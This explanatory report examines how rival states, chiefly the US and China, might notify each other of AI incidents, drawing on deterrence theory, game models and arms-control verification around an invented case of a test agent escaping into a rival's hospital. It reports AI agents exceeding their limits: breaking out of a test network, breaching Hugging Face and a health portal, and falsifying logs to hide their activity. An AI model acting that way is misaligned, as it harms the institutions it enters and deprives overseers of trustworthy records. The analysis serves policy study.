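# Notification of AI accidents and incidents between rival states

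## What it means to notify a rival of an AI incident

Notification of AI incidents between rival states means that one government tells another, soon after an event, that an AI system has gone wrong and what happened. Between the United States and China, this was only a proposal until September 2026, when the two governments agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for such incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

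In this invented case, a company in one country is testing an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking many steps on its own. The agent's goal is to break into a mock network, but an engineer has left one outbound connection open. The agent finds it, reaches the internet, tries a password it picked up along the way, and some hours later is inside the records system of a hospital in a rival country. The hospital's defenders see an intruder copying credentials and moving from machine to machine. They shut the system down, and ambulances go to other hospitals for the night. The defenders can trace the traffic to rented servers in the company's country, but not much further. Someone has to tell the minister by morning whether the intruder was an intelligence service, a criminal gang or a stray test, and any of the three could have left that trail.

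VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports, citing Reuters, that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither incident was between rival states. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, finds it unclear how the American or Chinese government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country.

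### Accident, incident and near miss

In the broad sense, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, unexpected behaviour, compromise or misuse causes harm or unauthorised effects. An AI accident is an incident that nobody intended. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, either by luck or because somebody stopped it. The hospital case is an accident. If a gang had stolen the agent and aimed it at the hospital, the event would be an incident but not an accident, because the gang intended it. The minister in the rival country cares less about this distinction than about whether the other government intended the event, which it did not in either case.

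A government that adopted a narrower definition would have fewer incidents to report. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), count an event as an incident only if it leads to actual harm. This includes harm to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and certain other legal protections, or to property, communities or the environment. They call an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard", and include near misses in this category. Suppose the hospital had locked the agent out at its first login, before it touched a record. This would probably be a hazard under the OECD definition, but it would be an incident under the broad one because the login is already an unauthorised effect.

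Perset and Aranda set an even higher bar for a "serious incident". Disruption to infrastructure has to be "serious and irreversible", so a one-night outage of a hospital's records system would not qualify unless a patient came to serious harm in the meantime. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal by Karson and Koh from the think tank IAPS, counts only single events that put lives or property in danger and call for a rapid response on a large scale. This excludes slow problems such as the gradual decline of a model's performance, and it might exclude the hospital outage too.

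All these thresholds are based on actual or potential harm, but the risk of a misreading depends on how much the event looks like an attack to those affected. A government could apply a harm threshold in good faith and not tell its rival about the hospital, even while the rival's cabinet was discussing retaliation.

The announcement of September 2026 did not settle which events count as AI incidents. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held with other laboratories and research centres. It lists the same question among the points that participants could not resolve.

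Intention can be hard to establish even for the government that has to explain itself. Shoker and colleagues describe how the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 civilians. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft, and that the crew kept believing this after the system had corrected the error. The commander meant to fire but not to kill civilians. To explain the incident honestly to Tehran that day, the United States would have had to say how much of the error lay with the machine, which investigators needed far longer to work out. AI systems that advise or act alongside people will make such questions more common.

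### Three classes of event

Events also differ in what the rival already knows about them, which matters at least as much for notification as the size of the harm.

The hospital case is an example of harm on the rival's territory. The rival knows about the damage before it has any explanation.

Now suppose that the agent stays in its own country and knocks out a regional power grid there, causing domestic harm that the rival may detect. Satellites show the blackout, and intelligence officers may notice that some military units have gone on alert. The rival is unharmed, but it has to guess why those units are on alert and whether the other government suspects sabotage, possibly by the rival.

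Finally, suppose the engineer spots the open connection and closes it while the agent is still probing. This is a contained near miss that the rival would never see. Only a few worried people in one building know about it, and the only record is a log file.

These classes are harder to tell apart than the examples suggest. An agent that entered the hospital, changed nothing and left has still acted on the rival's territory, and the rival may or may not discover it. A journalist, a former employee or a spy can reveal a near miss. A government deciding whether to send a notice has to guess which class the incident belongs to, because it does not know everything the rival can see.

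### What sets a notification apart

A short notification would be enough in the hospital case. It would give the time of the intrusion, the addresses of the servers and the credentials that the agent used. It would also state that a company had been running a test, that no one had ordered the intrusion, and whether the agent had stopped. States send such messages over an incident channel, a standing line with named contacts and procedures. The channel is a confidence-building measure, an agreed practice that reduces misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their weapons.

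A leaders' hotline can carry the same news, but it is meant for any kind of crisis, and it works only if a senior official already knows enough to talk and the other side answers. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon was crossing the United States, China's military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary, as Shoker and colleagues note. According to Karson and Koh, setting up a call on the military telephone link between the two countries takes 48 hours' notice. By then the hospital's systems would be running again, and the minister would have had to give her answer long before. Karson and Koh add that the people on existing lines lack the technical knowledge to judge what an AI incident means.

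A notification concerns an event that the sender did not plan and often does not yet fully understand. This differs from advance notice of a planned activity, such as a missile test or a military exercise, where the sender controls events and chooses the date. The AI counterpart of advance notice would be a warning that a company will run an agent test next week from a given set of servers. Such a warning might have helped the hospital's defenders, but it would have covered only the planned test, since nobody plans to lose control of an agent.

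Public disclosure means an account that anyone can read, such as a company's post about its own failure or an entry in one of the open databases that collect AI incidents from press reports. The rival learns of the incident along with everyone else, when the publisher chooses. A private notice can include details that a publisher has to leave out because they would help criminals, such as a password that still opens a hospital's records. Once a company has posted about an incident, a government reveals little by confirming it in a later notice.

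Notifying a rival also differs from the reporting that companies owe their own government. Karson and Koh choose "notification" over "reporting" because "reporting" sounds regulatory and the channel they propose is voluntary. A regulator can demand records and fine a company that hides them, whereas a rival state can do neither. Reports to an authority also tend to be long, because their purpose is learning. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, so that policymakers in one country can learn from harm in another. A minister who wants to know by morning whether her country is under attack needs much less information, and sooner.

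### Why companies know first

An AI agent is usually built around a language model. A person gives it a goal, and the model proposes a step, such as opening a web page or running a command. Software carries out the step and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next one. This can continue for hundreds of steps without human intervention. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They are mostly private, and they constantly test agents, including on tasks such as breaking into computers, to learn what the agents can do before customers or criminals find out.

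Knowledge of an incident tends to start inside the company that developed the agent. The agent runs on servers that the company owns or rents, the company's logs record its steps, and only the company's staff know what they asked it to do. A hospital that the agent breaks into may notice the intrusion before the developer does, but it cannot see the instruction behind it. Even the developer's knowledge has gaps, as the falsified logs in the Hugging Face case suggest.

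A notice to a rival depends on a series of steps, and a delay in any of them holds up the rest. An engineer has to recognise that something is wrong and tell a manager. The company has to tell its government, probably after consulting its lawyers. An office there has to judge the event serious enough to report, find out who handles contact with the rival government, and write the message. The rival government must then pass the warning to whoever needs it, such as a hospital.

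A government can notify a rival of an AI incident only if it learns of the incident itself. Other dangerous industries have long had laws to ensure that incidents are reported, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points to those in nuclear power, civil aviation, healthcare and pharmaceuticals. Karson and Koh judge the equivalent arrangements for AI to be underdeveloped in both the United States and China. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Karson and Koh would start work on a channel between the governments now, arguing that the risks are growing quickly and that negotiations take time anyway. They are probably right about the negotiations, but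 if the channel opens before the domestic rules exist, a government that hears nothing from its rival cannot tell whether the rival is hiding an incident or does not know about it.

### Reassurance and its price

Whether a government should send a notice depends on reassurance and the revelation cost. Reassurance means lowering the rival's estimate that the sender is attacking or means to attack, and officials name it as a purpose of the new arrangements. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that the dialogue with China was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The revelation cost is what the sender loses because the rival learns of a weakness, a capability or a lapse of control. Shoker and colleagues observe that states often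 avoid security agreements that require much openness about their capabilities. They suggest that states can cooperate on safety research and keep performance research to themselves, because the two are separate pursuits. An incident tends to involve both safety and performance, so a government that reports that a test agent got into a hospital by accident also reveals that the agent can get into hospitals.

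The balance between reassuring a rival and revealing information to it may differ by type of event. When an incident causes harm on the rival's territory, a notice could calm alarm there, and the rival's own investigators will eventually learn part of what it reveals. But the rival may not believe that an intrusion was accidental, since a government that had ordered one would have every reason to send the same message. When the harm is in the sender's own country but the rival may detect it, a notice can explain a blackout or an alert, but it also confirms a weakness that the rival had perhaps only partly seen. A contained near miss causes the rival no alarm, so the sender gives away all the information in the notice without any immediate reassurance in return, and could create worry. There are still reasons to tell the rival, because its own companies may be about to make the same mistake,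 and a habit of candour about small events might make a notice about a large one more credible. Most of these near misses would be left out under a cross-border trigger, a rule that makes an event notifiable only if it affects or may affect another state.

Proposals for AI usually draw on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement because in it two armed rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other and how their navies would discuss encounters that went wrong. The other usual model is the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which followed the Soviet silence over Chernobyl in 1986, because it requires a state to warn its neighbours of a civilian technological failure whose effects may cross the border.

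## When a notice reassures a rival

Both precedents assume that a government stays calmer when it hears what went wrong than when it has to guess. In 1960 many people feared that a meteor on a radar screen or a bomb falling from an aircraft could set off a nuclear war. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, replied that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident leads to war only if someone who sees it decides to attack. Governments can therefore reduce the danger by deciding less hastily, as well as by having fewer accidents.

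The haste comes from the advantage of striking first. If a country's missiles can survive an attack, its leaders can wait an hour for better evidence. If waiting could cause them to lose the missiles, a false alarm puts them under great pressure to fire, and they have to assume that their rival feels the same pressure. Schelling therefore distinguished how often a force has accidents from how likely those accidents are to lead to war. Bombers kept in the air around the clock may have more accidents than bombers on the ground, but a surprise attack cannot destroy them on their runways, so their owner has less reason to react to an ambiguous signal.

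Schelling thought a government could reduce its enemy's alarm by telling it that an accident had happened, asking it to wait, and letting it know that the sender also regarded the event as an accident. In the hospital case, the minister has to guess both who broke in and how the other government will interpret her response. If she puts her own cyber units on alert, officials across the border may expect retaliation and start preparing for it. A short message may not convince her that the intrusion was an accident, but it may persuade her to give the investigators another day.

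A message can also help after both sides have gone on alert. Each is then safer from attack, but neither wants to stand down first. Schelling expected that they would need to negotiate quickly to stand down together.

None of this requires the governments to trust each other. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) wrote that both superpowers wanted to avoid false alarms, panic and loss of control, whatever they thought of each other's good faith. He noted that ancient despots who hated each other exchanged hostages, and even deliberately exchanged spies so that authentic information would get through. Schelling and Morton Halperin based their book *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) on this common interest between potential enemies.

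### How suspicion feeds on itself

An unexplained event is more dangerous between governments that already expect the worst of each other. In *War and Misperception* (1988), the political scientist Robert Jervis describes a "spiral model" of conflict, in which two states could settle their differences but each wrongly sees the other as a menace. Each relies on threats to protect itself, and the threats confirm the other's fear.

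Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because leaders assume their own peaceful intentions are obvious. During the Korean War, American troops advanced towards the Chinese border. Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States did not threaten them. When China intervened, American leaders concluded that it was implacably hostile. After an accident at one of its companies, a government could make the same mistake as Acheson and send no notice because it assumes its innocence is obvious.

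Jervis adds that people pay more attention to dramatic events than to quiet cooperation. An agent inside a hospital's records system is dramatic, and the rival does not see the thousands of tests that stayed inside their mock networks. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, likewise warn that leaders may overreact to chance events.

Rising hostility does not prove that either state has misread the other. Jervis gives the example of the United States and Japan in the 1930s, whose threats to each other mostly revealed that their aims in China were incompatible. Better communication about individual incidents would not have removed that conflict.

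Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, turn the spiral model into a game. Each of two states either holds back or acts aggressively. A "normal" state would prefer peace, but it may be facing a "bad" one that always acts aggressively. The normal state gets a payoff of 1 if both hold back and 0 if both are aggressive. It gets −l if it holds back while the other is aggressive, and g, which is less than 1, if it is aggressive while the other holds back. Let μ be the probability that the other state is bad, and suppose that a normal opponent would hold back. Holding back is then worth (1 − μ) − μl on average, and aggression is worth (1 − μ)g. The state does at least as well by holding back if

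μ ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l).

The threshold falls as g or l rises. The more a state gains by going first, or loses by going second, the less suspicion it takes to make it attack, which agrees with Schelling's point about haste.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky then have the two states interact repeatedly, with one occasionally mistaking a peaceful act for an aggressive one. If both can see that the mistake has happened, two normal states that start with enough trust always reach peace eventually. The state whose act was misread understands why the other has turned hostile, and it keeps acting peacefully until the other reads it correctly. The outcome can be much worse if only the mistaken state knows what it thought it saw. Its retaliation then looks like unprovoked aggression, the other state responds in kind, and under some conditions a single early mistake leaves them in conflict permanently. Acemoglu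 and Wolitzky note that Andrew Kydd, using a game played only once, had expected such tragic spirals to make up a small proportion of conflicts, but in the repeated game they can be common even when mistakes are rare.

A notice could make both states aware of a misreading, particularly if the rival replies with its own account of what it saw. The minister would learn that a test had gone wrong, and the other government would learn that she had taken it for an attack. However, in the peaceful version of the game both states observe the mistake themselves, whereas the minister has only the other government's word that there was one.

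### Why a bare denial teaches little

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, objects that the usual accounts of spirals leave unclear why the innocent side cannot simply explain itself, since both sides stand to lose from a misreading. He argues that because war is costly, there are generally settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they miss these settlements is that leaders have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and an incentive to misrepresent it.

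In Fearon's model, state A decides how much territory to seize from state B, and B first announces how hard it would fight. If a fierce announcement would make A seize less, B would make one whether or not it meant to fight, so A would learn nothing from it. Fearon finds the same problem in July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's state secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning did little to change German minds, although Russia did later fight.

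The states in this model want to look tougher than they are, while a government reporting an accident wants to look harmless. The same logic applies, because attackers want to look harmless too. In the same crisis, the German chancellor pretended to go along with a British plan for mediation, partly so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. If the minister always stood down after hearing that an intrusion was an accident, every attacker would claim that its intrusion was one.

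Fearon allows two exceptions. An announcement can carry information if it involves a sacrifice or risk that would deter a state with something to hide, or if the two states deal with each other often enough, in similar enough situations, to make a reputation worth keeping. His examples of the first kind of signal include mobilising troops and signing alliances. Some of these can make war more likely, whereas an accident notice can involve a sacrifice or risk for the sender without threatening anybody.

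A believable notice would not address Fearon's other main cause of war, the commitment problem, in which states cannot rely on each other to keep a bargain once the balance of power has shifted. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both causes to the race for artificial superintelligence and puts more weight on commitment. A government that fears what its rival will do with a decisive lead in AI will not feel much safer after learning that an intrusion was a mistake.

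### What makes a notice costly to fake

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, applies the idea of costly signals to states that want to show they are peaceful. He finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The risk must be large enough to deter a state that means to exploit its rival, which has less to gain from taking it, but not so large that it deters a state that values cooperation. Kydd uses the model to discuss how the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev tried to reassure other states at the end of the Cold War.

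"Offensive realists" dispute this. They hold that states have to assume the worst about each other's intentions, so even two peaceful states end up competing (described in Yoder and Haynes, 2020).

For accident notices, Kydd's argument implies that the total harm to the sender matters less than the difference between the harm to an honest sender and the harm to an attacker. If a notice would harm both equally, the rival can't use it to tell them apart. Four features of a notice might create such a difference.

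Admitting fault is the most obvious way to make a notice credible, but probably the weakest. The sender's government looks careless, the company may face claims for damages, and officials may lose their jobs. An honest government faces the same consequences and might even mind them more. An intelligence service that has just copied a hospital's records may think a day of embarrassment is worth enduring to avoid retaliation. The admission becomes more informative if it brings consequences that an attacker would want to avoid, such as a criminal inquiry that would reach the people who gave the orders.

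Checkable facts do more to reassure a rival. The hospital can compare the servers, password and times in a notice with its own records. An honest sender only has to copy these details from the company's logs. An attacker has to either invent a story that fits everything the victim can see, without knowing how much that is, or give a true account that exposes its tools. Honest senders also have to reveal information they would rather keep secret.

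An offer of help can work in a similar way. The company could tell the hospital how to find and remove every copy of the agent, and send engineers to restore the records. An attacker that wanted to stay inside the hospital's network would lose its access by doing this, but one that only wanted a copy of the records, and already had it, could help without losing anything it wanted.

The effect of a notice depends on what the rival already knows when it arrives. If the sender writes before the hospital has noticed anything, the sender reveals an intrusion that might never have been discovered. The sender also admits that the agent came from its own country, which the hospital's defenders might have been unable to prove from a trail of rented servers. Few attackers would volunteer either fact. Once the victim has traced the intrusion, an attacker would lose much less by sending the same message,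 because there is little left to hide. But early accounts often contain errors, and the rival may mistake an honest correction for a change of story.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much such differences matter. All the numbers in this example are invented. A rival discovers an intrusion and thinks it deliberate with probability p = 0.3. It expects a state that has had an accident to send a notice with probability h = 0.8, and an attacker to send a false accident notice with probability f = 0.1. The rival's belief in an attack then becomes

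after a notice: pf / [pf + (1 − p)h]

after silence: p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − h)].

Of 100 such intrusions, 70 are accidents and 30 are attacks. The rival receives a notice after 56 of the accidents and a false notice after 3 of the attacks. That makes 59 notices, so after a notice it puts the chance of an attack at 3/59, or about 5%. It hears nothing in the other 41 cases, 27 of which are attacks, so after silence it puts the chance at 27/41, or about 66%.

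If attackers lie with probability 0.8, the rival receives 80 notices, of which 24 are false, and 6 of the 20 cases without a notice are attacks. Both proportions are 30%, the same as the rival's initial estimate of the chance of an attack. The last row of the table below covers a practice that few honest states follow.

| Chance of a notice after an accident | Chance of a false notice after an attack | Belief in an attack after a notice | Belief in an attack after silence |
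|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 5% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 18% | 33% |

A working notification practice makes a rival more suspicious of silence. The rival's average suspicion across the 100 cases is still 30%, because the practice only moves suspicion from governments that send notices to those that do not. The silent cases include 14 accidents, some of which the government may not have reported because the company had not told it. Such a government would look guiltier than if the practice had never existed. If the rival knows that governments often fail to hear of accidents, as in the last row, it will infer little from silence. It will also find notices less reassuring, because a larger share of them will be false.

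Whether this makes retaliation against innocent states less likely depends on how suspicious the rival must be before it retaliates. Suppose the minister would retaliate whenever she thought the chance of an attack was above 20%. Without notices she would retaliate in all 100 cases, 70 of them accidents. With the practice in the first row she would retaliate in 41 cases, 14 of them accidents. But if her threshold were 50%, she would never retaliate without notices, and the practice would lead her to retaliate against those 14 innocent states. She would also respond to 27 real attacks, so she may still prefer that outcome. A practice like this therefore protects innocent states most when the rival is quick to retaliate, as in the crises that worried Schelling.

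The example leaves out the criminal gang. A government whose territory a gang has used may have nothing to report, and the rival could mistake its silence for guilt. That government would need a way to say that it has investigated the intrusion and found no accident of its own. The example also assumes that ministers revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but experiments are a better guide to how people respond to claims of accident.

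A rival learns nothing from notices that are easy to fake, as the second row shows, and notices that were once informative can become uninformative. The figure of 0.1 for false notices depends on attackers' choices, and a lie is most useful to them when the rival believes notices. If lying did attackers no harm, they would lie more often as the rival came to trust notices, until the rival stopped believing them. This is Fearon's argument again, and it means that the figure can stay low only if lying continues to harm the attacker.

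### "It was an accident" as an excuse

The most serious objection to notification is that it could give attackers a ready-made excuse. A state that wanted to probe a rival's hospitals could run its operation through an AI company and apologize for an accident if someone noticed. An established incident channel might make this easier, because the attacker would know what a proper notice looks like, and a rival that had promised to treat notices calmly would find it awkward to accuse the sender of lying. A rival that had been fooled once might also stop believing notices from honest governments.

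Attackers can already claim an accident without a channel, so the objection holds only if a channel would make the claim more believable or easier to make. Many attackers would not want to make it at all. If the rival cannot trace an intrusion, the attacker does better to keep quiet than to admit that the agent was its own. The excuse mainly appeals to attackers who have been traced or expect to be.

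One reply to the objection is that the rival can check the details. Schelling suggested keeping observers on standby who, in a crisis, could go where the host country invited them and report home. For an AI incident, they might inspect the company's servers and interview the engineers. This would expose a notice describing a test that never took place, but not an attacker that had arranged a real test, with real engineers, and had someone leave the outbound connection open on purpose. Every fact in the notice would then be true except the claim that nobody intended the result. Jervis saw a similar difficulty with spying, since leaders who could listen to an adversary's private deliberations could not rely on what they heard because the adversary could use that access to deceive them. Even an honest company's logs may be false, as in the Hugging Face case.

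Repeated dealings offer another safeguard, because a state that expects to report many accidents over the years has a reason to report honestly, as Fearon's exception for reputation implies. Its rival can also look for patterns across notices. Stray agents should end up in many kinds of places, so a run of "accidents" in naval shipyards and electricity control rooms would look suspicious. But such patterns take many incidents to show, and serious incidents may be rare. The next incident may involve a different kind of system, or a new government that cares little about its predecessor's reputation. A patient attacker could also report a series of small accidents honestly, then use the trust it had earned to pass off one large attack as an accident.

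Punishment can deter a lie only if the liar is likely to be caught. Suppose that a believed lie saves an attacker a loss of G, and that exposure adds a loss of C to whatever the attacker would have lost over the attack itself. If the chance of exposure is q, lying is worthwhile when (1 − q)G > qC. If q were one in ten, a figure chosen only for illustration, C would have to be at least nine times G to remove the incentive to lie. The rival can raise C by threatening to close the channel or publish the evidence, but closing the channel would also deprive it of honest notices, so it might hesitate to carry out the threat. Exposure may also come years later, after the attacker has got what it wanted. And the officials who send a false notice may believe it themselves, if an intelligence service has told them that its operation was a company's failed test. Those officials would not fear being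 caught in a lie, and the people who did lie might never have to answer to the rival.

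## What a failure report gives away

An honest government would often rather keep secret the details that would convince a rival that an intrusion was an accident. The revelation cost, meaning how much the government loses by sharing these details, varies because some stay useful for only hours and others for years.

### Four kinds of revelation

A notice in the hospital case has to mention the outbound connection that the engineer left open and the password that let the agent in. A spy could use the connection to get into the company, but only until the engineer closes it. The password belongs to the hospital, so the rival gains by learning that it has leaked, and the sender loses nothing. A flaw in software that thousands of organisations run is much riskier to share. The rival's intelligence service could exploit it wherever administrators had not yet installed a fix, and some take months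 to do so. A trick that makes the AI model ignore its instructions might work for even longer, since the company's next model may share the weakness.

The rival also learns from the notice that an agent can break into a hospital without human help. If this is news, its developers now know the capability is possible, and its generals know they may have to defend against it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) notes that states have a reason to hide their technology because even proof that something works can intensify competition. The information loses its value when the rival builds something similar or the company starts selling the model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, most American capabilities would stay secret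 for less than a year, and a Chinese capability might not surprise the United States.

If a report reveals weak safeguards, the rival's spies learn that the company may be easy to steal a model from, and the rival's diplomats can bring up the lapse whenever the sender lectures others about safety. An engineer can close a connection in minutes, but making a whole company more careful takes much longer. The sender may also struggle to prove that anything has changed, so the rival could keep treating the company as careless for years after it has reformed.

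A notice may also show how the sender detected the failure. If an alarm in the company's own logs went off, a thief learns which alarm to avoid. Disclosure does the most harm if an intelligence agency noticed the intrusion because it was already reading the hospital's traffic. The rival's counter-intelligence officers would know where to look from a single timestamp that only someone inside the network could have recorded, and the agency might lose access it spent years building. The sender therefore has a reason to leave out some of the facts that the hospital could check.

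### What silence tells a rival

Economists have long studied a similar choice faced by sellers who know more about a product than buyers do. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) concluded that such a seller gains nothing by keeping quiet. Both papers assume that the seller can withhold the truth but cannot lie, that disclosure is free, and that buyers know the seller has the information.

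In a simple example, ten governments have AI programmes with safety scores from 1 to 10, and each can prove its score. If they all stay silent, a rival assumes each has the average score, 5.5. Governments with scores of 6 or more do better by disclosing their scores, so they do. The rival now knows that a silent government has a score between 1 and 5, and assumes 3. That gives the governments with scores of 4 and 5 a reason to disclose. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the government with a score of 1 is silent, and the rival can infer its score from its silence.

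Governments may need an agreement because they won't always report harmless accidents unprompted, even to keep a rival from imagining something worse. A rival often cannot tell whether a company has informed its government, no government can prove that nothing else went wrong, and disclosure has drawbacks for the government that reports.

Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, worked out what happens when publishing information harms the company that publishes it, for instance by helping its competitors. Take a simplified version in which a company's value v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and publishing it costs the company c. If managers keep quiet whenever v is below some threshold t, investors value a silent company at t/2, the average of the values it might be hiding. A manager exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so

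t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

If publishing costs 1, companies worth less than 2 stay silent. If it costs 3, companies worth less than 6 stay silent, and if it costs 5 or more, no company publishes. Investors can no longer assume the worst of a silent company, because its news may have been fairly good but not good enough to justify the cost of publishing.

The revelation cost has the same effect between governments, because a rival that knows how much a notice would give away has less reason to read silence as guilt. But in Verrecchia's model the cost is the same for every company, while the revelation cost of an AI incident probably rises with its seriousness, since an agent that does more damage also shows more skill. Governments might therefore report minor accidents and withhold the serious ones, which a rival most needs to understand.

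### Openness that helps an attacker

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the same difficulty has prevented many arms control agreements. Inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. Rivals therefore seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when both would save money by doing so. Fear of cheating is an incomplete explanation, because a state could ease that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

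In their model, state B may secretly arm, and state A may respond by arming or going to war. B can open itself to monitoring at some level τ. A higher τ makes A more likely to catch B cheating, but it may also improve A's prospects in a conflict. A deal that relies on B's openness is possible only if

τ(min) ≤ τ(max),

where τ(min) is the least openness that would deter B from cheating and τ(max) is the most that B can allow before A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If openness had no effect on A's military prospects, the two states could always reach a deal, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. B would simply open up as far as necessary.

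Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several periods. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed how weak its forces were. A government with an embarrassing AI accident has a similar worry. The great powers did limit large warships between the wars, because they could check each other's shipbuilding by espionage, without inspectors.

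A notice exposes less than an inspection because the sender chooses what to include. But Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of openness too, and point out that readers can draw conclusions the writer did not intend. The danger also depends on what other secrets are held at the same site or tied to the same technology. Coe and Vaynman expect monitoring to be safer where civilian firms run the sites and play no part in security, which describes some AI companies better than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that monitoring exposes more when a technology is used in many military and civilian activities. If the agent in the hospital shares its underlying model with a military planning tool, an account of how the agent failed may help the rival make the planning tool fail. An article in War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to the verification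 of AI agreements, and warns that access that reassures a rival can also reveal vulnerabilities the rival could exploit in a later crisis.

A confidential intermediary might ease the problem. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) studies governments that hold secret evidence of another state's nuclear violations but fear sharing it would expose their sources. An international organisation that can keep secrets can examine the evidence and act on it without publishing it. The paper finds that after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more with it and there were fewer undeclared nuclear facilities around the world.

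In the hospital case, the company could show its complete logs to a body of this kind, which would tell the minister only whether they were consistent with an accident. The evidence from the IAEA supports this only indirectly, because a government that accuses another state wants the organisation to act, whereas one that reports its own failure gives the organisation power over itself. Both rivals would have to trust the body, and its staff would need to read the logs overnight. People outside the body can also leak information. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) describes a document about Iran's nuclear programme that, according to the Associated Press, was leaked to it by officials from a country critical of the programme. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for the agencies that provide it and the organisations that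 receive it, but considers sharing critical to effective verification.

Publishing everything would avoid the need for an intermediary, but it could also do harm. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicizing violations can undermine the rules, both by showing how often states break them and by making the violations look more threatening. Frequent published reports of AI failures might likewise persuade each government that its rivals' systems were out of control.

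### Learning about a rival during a race

A notice may do some of its harm later, by changing how carefully the rival develops its own systems. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) introduced the model that most later work starts from. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each competitor has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety, which is subtracted from its capability to give its score. The competitor with the highest score wins, and may cause a disaster if it skimped on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* compares races in which competitors know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. When the competitors were bitter enemies, knowing everyone's capability was more dangerous than knowing only their own.

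Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the race and applied it to two states. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. A safe victory by the rival is worth 1 − η, where η measures enmity. If P is state 1's chance of winning, and s₁ and s₂ are the chances that each would avoid a disaster if it won, state 1 expects

P·s₁ + (1 − P)·(1 − η)·s₂.

P depends on the difference between the two states' scores and on the "decisiveness" of the race. Luck matters most in an indecisive race, while the higher scorer always wins a perfectly decisive one. In the perfectly decisive case, a leader whose capability exceeds its rival's by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a lead of 0.6 means a one-in-three chance of disaster. If both states discovered that the lead was only 0.3, the chance would double to two in three. If they discovered that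 it was much wider than 0.6, the leader could be careful and still win.

Averaged over all the capabilities the states might have, knowing neither side's capability is at least as safe as knowing only one's own. Knowing both is safer than knowing only one's own when the race is not very decisive, because a state that sees it is far behind stops cutting corners. When the race is highly decisive, knowing both is more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with events of the late 1950s. The United States learned from the launch of Sputnik that a rival was just ahead, and it hurried its own satellite programme. In the missile race, the Soviet Union boasted of an arsenal it did not have, private American estimates put the Soviets far ahead, and the United States built rapidly. By 1961 the United States had learned that the estimates were wrong and that it had 40 missiles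 to the Soviet Union's 4, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

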